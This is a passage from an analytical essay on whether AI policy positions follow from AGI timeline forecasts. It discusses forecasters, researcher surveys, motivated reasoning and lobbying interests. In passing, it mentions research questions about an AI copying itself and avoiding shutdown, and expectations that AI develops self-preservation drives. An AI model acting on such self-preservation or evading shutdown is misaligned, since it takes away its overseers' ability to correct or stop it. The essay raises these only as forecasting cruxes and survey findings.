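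Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change and prefer lighter rules. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products, and people and organizations adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

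Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, better defenses against software attacks help whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because those policies concentrate power and leave society fragile if a dangerous model leaks anyway.

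Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience depends partly on their forecast, because hospitals and software companies need time to adapt. Their objection to concentrated power doesn't depend on the forecast, so if they came to expect superintelligence in two years, they might lose confidence that defenses could keep up but still object to giving three companies control of it.

They also support measures that would make sense even if other forecasts proved right, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. In November 2025 they wrote an article for the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* authors. The two groups expected very different things from the next few years, but agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting were worthwhile and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that superintelligence,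 if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology.

Narayanan was still a skeptic a year later, in November 2026, when Williams (2026) listed him in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* among the "responsible sceptics", who accept that AI is progressing fast but doubt that superintelligence will soon transform the world. Williams, who leans the same way, argues that the best skeptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He adds that none of these arguments is conclusive, so skeptics must allow that they may be wrong, and society must take that into account in its decisions. A skeptic who follows this advice can support some precautions without changing their forecast.

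### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is worried about AI but moved in the opposite direction from these skeptics, lengthening its forecast around January 2026. *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the most likely year for AI to code autonomously. The new forecast put that in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, the Irish Examiner reported. The project later reversed the change.

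That move was smaller than it looked. Kokotajlo said the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still". In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The dates soon began to move earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the three forecasters' timelines as slightly shorter. METR's report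 on Anthropic then caused the sharp revision in November.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Policy recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Superintelligence in 2034 | — |
| April | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | — |
| July | Smarter-than-human AI probably within 1 to 10 years | An international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 |
| August | Slightly shorter | Tentative rules to slow American companies, possibly before any deal |
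| November | AI able to replace the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 | An industry-wide pause, or a substantial slowdown, then an international deal |

The AI Futures Project did not ask for less after publishing later forecast dates in January. In July it published its first detailed plan, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Without the deal, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030. All AI research becomes public so that governments can enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed in the announcement post, also called *AI 2040*, that the plan was a recommendation and not a prediction.

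The earlier AGI dates forecast in November changed the timing of the recommendation more than its content. Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development, and still wanted an international agreement to follow. On December 1, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should be paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If China refused a deal, he argued, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

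Even the change in timing began before November. In *AI 2040*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. By August 5, when the forecast had barely moved, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it might be better to start domestically. They were responding to the open letter by AI company employees that Ball also signed, and they argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy or steal.

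A week after the new forecast, Larsen and Dean (2026) made a more specific proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then shift computing power away from research on more capable models. In their example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and more goes to serving customers and to safety. They estimate that capping the research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

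The decision model may explain why the project's forecasts could move so far without changing its aims. If a replacement law would take three years and the conditional risk is only 0.1, the benefit of early rules is 6.9 when the median forecast is eight years away and 22.5 when it is a year and a half away. Both figures exceed the cost of 5, and the project thinks the risk is far higher than 0.1. The forecast would have to move decades later to test whether the project's support for strict rules depends on it.

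The AI Futures Project kept its policy views when its forecast for superintelligence moved to 2034. Anyone who does not fault it for that should not assume that a skeptic was insincere for keeping their policy views when their AGI forecast moved from 2060 to 2045.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Individual cases may be unusual, so it helps to look at large groups. The research organization AI Impacts ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys that Ord compared, and an earlier one in 2016. It asked for forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", its term for machines that outdo human workers at every task, and asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority.

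| Survey | Respondents | Median year for high-level machine intelligence | Want more priority for safety research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% |

Shorter AGI forecasts do not appear to have driven support for safety research. Support rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, when the predicted year hardly changed, and by one point between 2022 and 2023, when the predicted year moved 13 years earlier. The time left until the predicted year did shrink by about seven years in the first period because time passed, but it shrank by twice as much in the second. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys.

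This comparison can't show how any one person changed, because each round had different respondents. Wanting more safety research is also a much weaker position than wanting a law. Finally, respondents rated how much priority safety research should get compared with what it had at the time. Safety research received far more attention in 2023 than in 2022, so the same answer may have meant wanting more in 2023.

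The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, so respondents may not have a settled forecast on which to base a policy view. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when all occupations would become fully automatable, which sounds much like the question about high-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the median answer to the other question.

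In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked directly about the timeline premise. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

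Of these respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since the two percentages add up to 119%, at least about 19% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

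Those respondents may have had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a biological attack planned with a weaker model's help. If so, they had already separated the two questions that the argument for waiting joins. Only 17% of respondents thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so many people who considered AGI too distant to worry about did not object to others working on its safety.

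Field also found that opinions clustered. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. They also tended to want AGI built sooner. People in the opposing cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they knew more about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

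A sample with a 10% response rate can't show how common these views are among AI researchers. Many of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, where participants may have learned similar arguments. The clusters are more useful, because they suggest that many people derive their views on danger, control and timing from a general picture of AI. Someone with such a picture could revise their forecast without changing their other views.

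### What correlations can show about one person

A survey could find that people with short timelines support regulation much more than people with long ones, even if nobody's policy view depended on a forecast. That finding alone wouldn't show that short timelines cause people to support regulation.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half belong to a community that worries about AI. Forty of the 50 members expect AGI soon, compared with 10 of the 50 outsiders. Whatever their forecast, 90% of members and 30% of outsiders support regulation. Across the whole group, 39 of the 50 people who expect AGI soon (78%) support regulation, compared with 21 of the 50 who don't (42%). This 36-point gap comes from community membership, so changing one person's forecast would not change their view on regulation.

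A survey could also find no correlation between people's forecasts and their views on regulation even if every respondent's view depended on their forecast. If AGI seemed closer, half might support regulation because they feared an accident, and half might oppose it because they feared losing a race with China. These effects would cancel out in the average.

A correlation between forecasts and policy views still helps an observer set the odds before looking at a particular skeptic, as the Bayesian test requires. If the two rarely went together in any group, they would be less likely to go together in this skeptic. But only evidence about the same person before and after a change can show whether the forecast mattered to them.

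The adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute followed the same people over several weeks. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 stayed near 0.1%, while the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%, so most of the disagreement remained.

Of the cruxes that would be settled by 2030, one of the most useful for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Settling it was still expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was about things that no near-term event would settle, such as how quickly dangerous capabilities would follow human-level AI and how well society would respond.

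The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance and the median worried participant 40%. The skeptics were therefore less confident that advanced AI would be safe than their figure for 2100 suggests. Many of them expected the danger to develop slowly, so a shorter AGI forecast would change their views only if they thought it also left people less time to respond.

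## Sincere reasons, replaced reasons and rationalization

When someone gives up a forecast but keeps the policy view they had used it to defend, there are three common explanations. They may have had other reasons all along. They may have lost one reason and honestly found another. Or they may have disliked the policy from the start and picked reasons to fit.

A hypothetical columnist opposed a licensing bill in 2023 because she thought AGI was 40 years away. By 2026 she expects it in five years, and she now opposes the bill because licenses would protect the largest AI companies from competition. She may have had this concern in 2023 but written about the forecast because it was easier to explain. She may have learned of the problem in 2025, when she saw a similar law drive small companies out of business. Or she may have looked for a new objection when her forecast changed, and would have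 accepted any respectable one. Her 2026 column could be identical in all three cases.

Philosophers would distinguish the cases by what the columnist bases her belief on. But to tell them apart in practice, an observer needs evidence about how people form such views and what she said earlier.

### Solution aversion

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its implications are welcome. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested one form, in which people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it. They ran four studies, three about the environment and one about crime.

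In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a response based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated a free-market response, such as innovative green technology. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market response. The type of response made no difference to what Democrats believed.

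Liberals showed the same tendency in the crime study. Those who favored gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The samples were small, between 120 and 188 people per experiment. If 120 people divide evenly by party and by remedy, each group has only 30, and a measured gap of 33 percentage points is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. Campbell and Kay said larger samples would give a clearer picture.

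*Not My Pandemic* (2021), a later experiment with 438 participants, tested the same idea on COVID-19. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the researchers highlighted government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorization of vaccines when the researchers highlighted market solutions, but that result concerns support for a policy rather than beliefs about the danger of the virus. The experiment supports the general idea but does not replicate the original test.

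Not all related findings have been successfully replicated. The entry *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to reproduce that effect, which failed.

Solution aversion suggests that people who dislike AI regulation will resist believing that AGI is close. Skeptics who shortened their forecasts did the opposite, so solution aversion can't explain their new forecasts. But their dislike of regulation could now be influencing a different factual belief. Someone who expects AGI in five years can still avoid supporting an unwelcome law by deciding that AGI will be safe, or that society will get plenty of warning. An experimenter could look for this by telling some respondents about a federal licensing agency and others about private insurance, then asking everyone how dangerous AI is.

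Supporters of regulation can make the same mistake. Someone who hates the idea of racing China to build AGI may underestimate how close China is.

Accepting a new fact while keeping an old policy view does not by itself show motivated reasoning. In *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?* (2021), Rode and Ditto reviewed experiments that told people about the scientific consensus on climate change. Nearly all of them raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree, but the effect on support for climate policy was mixed. Experiments that made climate change seem closer in place or time mostly had little effect on attitudes, although some worked better on conservatives. Menon and Zhang's experiment with dates for automation had a similar result. Most people seem to hold policy views that no single fact decides, so AI skeptics are not unusual in this respect.

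### Core beliefs and coalitions

Political scientists have a broader explanation for stubborn policy views, the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. As Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, describe it, people make sense of policy disputes with three levels of belief:

- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as a commitment to free markets.
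- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field. An example would be the belief that the state should leave AI research alone.
- Secondary beliefs are narrower and concern matters such as how to design or enforce a particular rule.

A coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. According to the framework, people will give up secondary beliefs before admitting weakness in their policy core beliefs, and the lineup of allies and opponents in a major dispute will stay fairly stable for about a decade.

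If AGI forecasts are secondary beliefs, a skeptic could change their forecast, accept a reporting rule and keep opposing a central regulator for years. Dean Ball's record looks much like this. This pattern doesn't require dishonesty, since people interpret new information in light of what they already believe, and someone with long experience of bad regulators has no obvious reason to disregard it when a forecast changes.

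The evidence for the framework's predictions about belief and coalition stability is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt report that researchers have found both defection and stability among coalition members. They also cite a study in which opponents learned from each other about policy core beliefs, which the study's researchers had not expected based on the framework.

It is also unclear where an AGI forecast belongs in the hierarchy. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) counts people's definitions of the problem among their policy core beliefs, and "AGI is close" is arguably part of how someone defines the problem of AI. If an observer labels a belief secondary only after seeing it change, the prediction can never fail.

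Lake's master's thesis applies the framework to the European Union's AI Act by comparing submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation with the law that the EU adopted in 2024. The submissions formed clusters of shared beliefs that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Proposals about oversight and administrative responsibility survived into the law more visibly than broad statements of values. But the submissions show what people wanted at only one time, so the thesis cannot show whether anyone's core beliefs outlasted their secondary ones.

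AI policy may also be too young for the framework. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023) explain how beliefs should fit together in an established field. For example, someone who values market freedom will want climate policy to follow market principles, and so prefer voluntary measures to mandatory ones. Ingold and colleagues expect these connections to be looser in new fields, where most participants have not yet formed definite views. If that is right, people's positions on AI should have been easier to change in 2023 than they will be in 2033.

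The framework is more helpful for predicting when opponents learn from each other. They should learn most at moderate levels of conflict, because people ignore quiet issues and get defensive about fierce ones. Ball told 80,000 Hours that journalists from Germany and Japan had contacted him about SB 1047, while SB 53 caused far less controversy. He and its supporters agreed in that calmer dispute. But SB 53 was also a weaker bill, which may be why it caused less controversy.

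Weible and Nohrstedt also describe the "devil shift", a tendency to exaggerate how powerful and malicious one's opponents are. LeCun accuses Amodei of inflating dangers to get open models banned, and critics of AI companies are quick to attribute a skeptic's views to the skeptic's salary. Some such accusations will be true, but people in a bitter dispute would make them whether or not they were, so what each person has said and done is better evidence.

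### Was the reason on record earlier?

A practical test for rationalization is whether the person gave their current reason for opposing regulation before their forecast changed. This requires the date of the change and an earlier dated statement that uses the same reason against the same type of rule. If that statement exists, the person did not invent the reason to replace the forecast.

Passing this check does not show that the reason was decisive, or even sincere. Someone could have adopted several convenient arguments in 2023 and kept the ones that still worked in 2026. Prolific writers also pass too easily, because someone who has published an essay every week for two years has probably mentioned most objections to AI regulation at least once. It therefore matters whether the earlier statement presented the reason as important.

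Failing the check is only limited evidence. Matthew Barnett shortened his forecast in December 2022 and argued against an indefinite pause in September 2023. The best-known proposal for a pause, the open letter that Bengio signed, appeared between those dates. Barnett had little reason to publish objections to a pause before people were seriously proposing one.

| Person and change | Surviving reason | Earlier record |
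| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, more confident of powerful AI in September 2024 | Threatened professions would use a regulator to protect their jobs | Yes, in August 2024 |
| Ball, same change | Early rules are hard to undo | A related worry about setting a precedent, in 2024 |
| Ball, same change | Open models protect against concentrated power | Named in 2025 as his original motive |
| Cowen, declared that AGI had arrived in April 2025 | Slower growth does great harm | Yes, in 2018, before he applied it to AI |
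| Cowen, same change | American restraint would help China | Yes, in spring 2023 |

Cowen does well on this check, since both of his reasons were on record years before he called o3 AGI. LeCun's main objections were on record in 2023, but the check isn't very informative in his case because his forecast never clearly shortened.

Ball's objection to regulators also passes the test, because he raised it about a month before o1-preview came out and made nearly the same argument a year later. His claim that early rules are hard to undo is a weaker match, because in 2024 he was worried about setting a precedent for laws on other new technologies. He could have developed the later worry from the earlier one, or arrived at it separately.

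### Ball's account of his own motive

Ball's defense of open models is harder to classify because he has said that his public arguments left out his main motive. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he got into AI policy to defend open source because he feared the concentration of power. In public he had talked more about how open models help innovation and the spread of new technology. He said he had been trying to suit the "locally optimal discursive environment", and agreed when Wiblin took this to mean saying things that make sense to people.

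He added that the public arguments were "also true", so he was admitting to choosing among reasons he believed, which is common in politics and different from lying. A writer who told a 2024 audience that AI companies might one day overpower everyone else could easily have sounded like a crank.

If Ball's account is accurate, he had other reasons all along. The account also fits the rest of his record. He already expected transformative AI by the end of the decade when he fought SB 1047, and fear of an all-powerful AI company makes sense only for someone who takes very powerful AI seriously. He told Wiblin that AI could produce an economy like South Korea's, where by his rough figures about 30 families own companies that produce some 60% of GDP. A shorter timeline would make his fear of such a company more urgent.

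But Ball was speaking from memory, and he remembers his opposition to SB 1047 as milder than what he wrote at the time. Many 80,000 Hours listeners worry about AI catastrophe and concentrated power, so the motive he described in the 2025 interview suited them as well as his talk of innovation had suited readers in 2024. An essay, email or private draft from 2024 that gave concentrated power as his reason for defending open models would be better evidence than the interview.

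His admission also shows a limit of the prior-record check. If people publish the reasons that suit their readers, they may have held other reasons that don't appear in the record. Observers should therefore be slower to conclude that a newly stated reason is newly invented. Skeptics who benefit from this caution also have to accept that nobody can take their published reasons as a full account of why they oppose a bill.

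### Money, jobs and company strategy

LeCun has worked throughout the debate for companies with an interest in the outcome. Meta released open models, which SB 1047 might have made too risky to distribute. He then moved to AMI Labs, which gains if investors share his doubts about language models, and which rules on research would also restrict. He kept the same policy view, but it suited both companies, so the move is a poor test of whether their interests influenced him.

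Ball's affiliations changed more. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he listed affiliations with the Mercatus Center, Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation. He also thanked people on several sides of the debate, including Adam Thierer, who favors permissionless innovation, and Daniel Kokotajlo.

Ball had published his objections to a central regulator almost two years before he joined OpenAI, so the job did not create them. But companies prefer to hire people whose views they like, and policy writers know this. After he joined, he became more open to slowing AI development, which would not be expected of someone simply defending the industry. However, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reacted favorably to Amodei's plan for slower development, so Ball's new view did not put him in conflict with Altman.

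The campaign against strict AI rules is well funded. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman are among the contributors to Leading the Future, a political action committee. The committee has ties to an advocacy group that launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. The Daily Signal reports that another group, Innovation Council Action, plans to spend $100 million to oppose AI regulation.

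Companies can also change their positions for reasons unrelated to forecasts. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within 15 months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Forecasts were generally getting shorter in those years, so he probably didn't change position because he thought AGI had become more distant. OpenAI's commercial interests are a more plausible reason, although he could have sincerely supported regulation in general and disliked that particular provision.

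People who favor regulation have interests too. Third Way's *An AI Agenda for a New Era* notes that effective altruists have funded or founded think tanks that focus on AI risk. A researcher paid by donors worried about extinction has a reason not to conclude that the danger is small. Auditors and insurers get customers when the law requires audits and insurance. Anthropic supported SB 53, and a company that markets itself as careful may gain when the law makes its competitors more careful.

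One hypothesis in the advocacy coalition framework is that leaders of groups formed for a cause have less freedom to express beliefs and policy positions than leaders of groups that defend material interests. On that view, the head of an AI safety charity who came to believe that AGI was 50 years away might have more trouble saying so than a lobbyist would have changing positions when members' profits changed. The framework's hypotheses about coalitions have mixed support, but this one is a useful correction to the assumption that only companies have reasons to stick to their public positions.

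People on each side also have conflicting interests. A safety researcher who owns Anthropic shares may lose money if development slows. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that letting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google heavily influence AI policy can be a form of regulatory capture. That criticism applies whether a company lobbies for or against a bill, and LeCun would agree with much of it. The paper's proposed remedy includes more lobbying by workers, who have their own jobs to protect.

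Some evidence suggests that interests do not explain everything. Lake's clusters cut across industry and civil society, whereas each should have had its own cluster if money and employers decided people's views on AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information. It looked for information capture, in which regulated companies gain control of a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit, and found little evidence that comments alone achieve this. Companies may still have influence through campaign spending, private meetings and job offers, which do not show up in public comments.

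### Whether motive matters to the argument

One could object that motive is irrelevant. Whether early rules are hard to undo doesn't depend on who pays Ball, and a reader can investigate the question by looking at how often legislatures have revised similar laws. It would be a mistake to reject his argument because he works for OpenAI, or to reject a study of deceptive AI because a worried donor paid for it.

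The objection is correct about arguments that readers can check for themselves. But when Ball says that officials would design safety standards badly, or Bengio says that society may have only a few years to prepare, most readers must decide how far to trust the speaker. Motive matters in that decision, along with expertise and past accuracy.

Motive also affects what a speaker leaves out. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests on a model and publishes only the seven that the model passed. Every published result is accurate, but readers will think the model is safer than it is. An advocate can mislead people the same way by choosing among true arguments. Readers should look for the three missing results without ignoring the seven.

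A legislator who wants to win over an opponent also has reason to care about motive. In 2024, a legislator who took Ball's published arguments for open models at face value might have offered startups a subsidy to offset any harm to innovation. If Ball really feared that a few companies would end up with all the power, the subsidy would not have satisfied him, but an exemption for open models might have.
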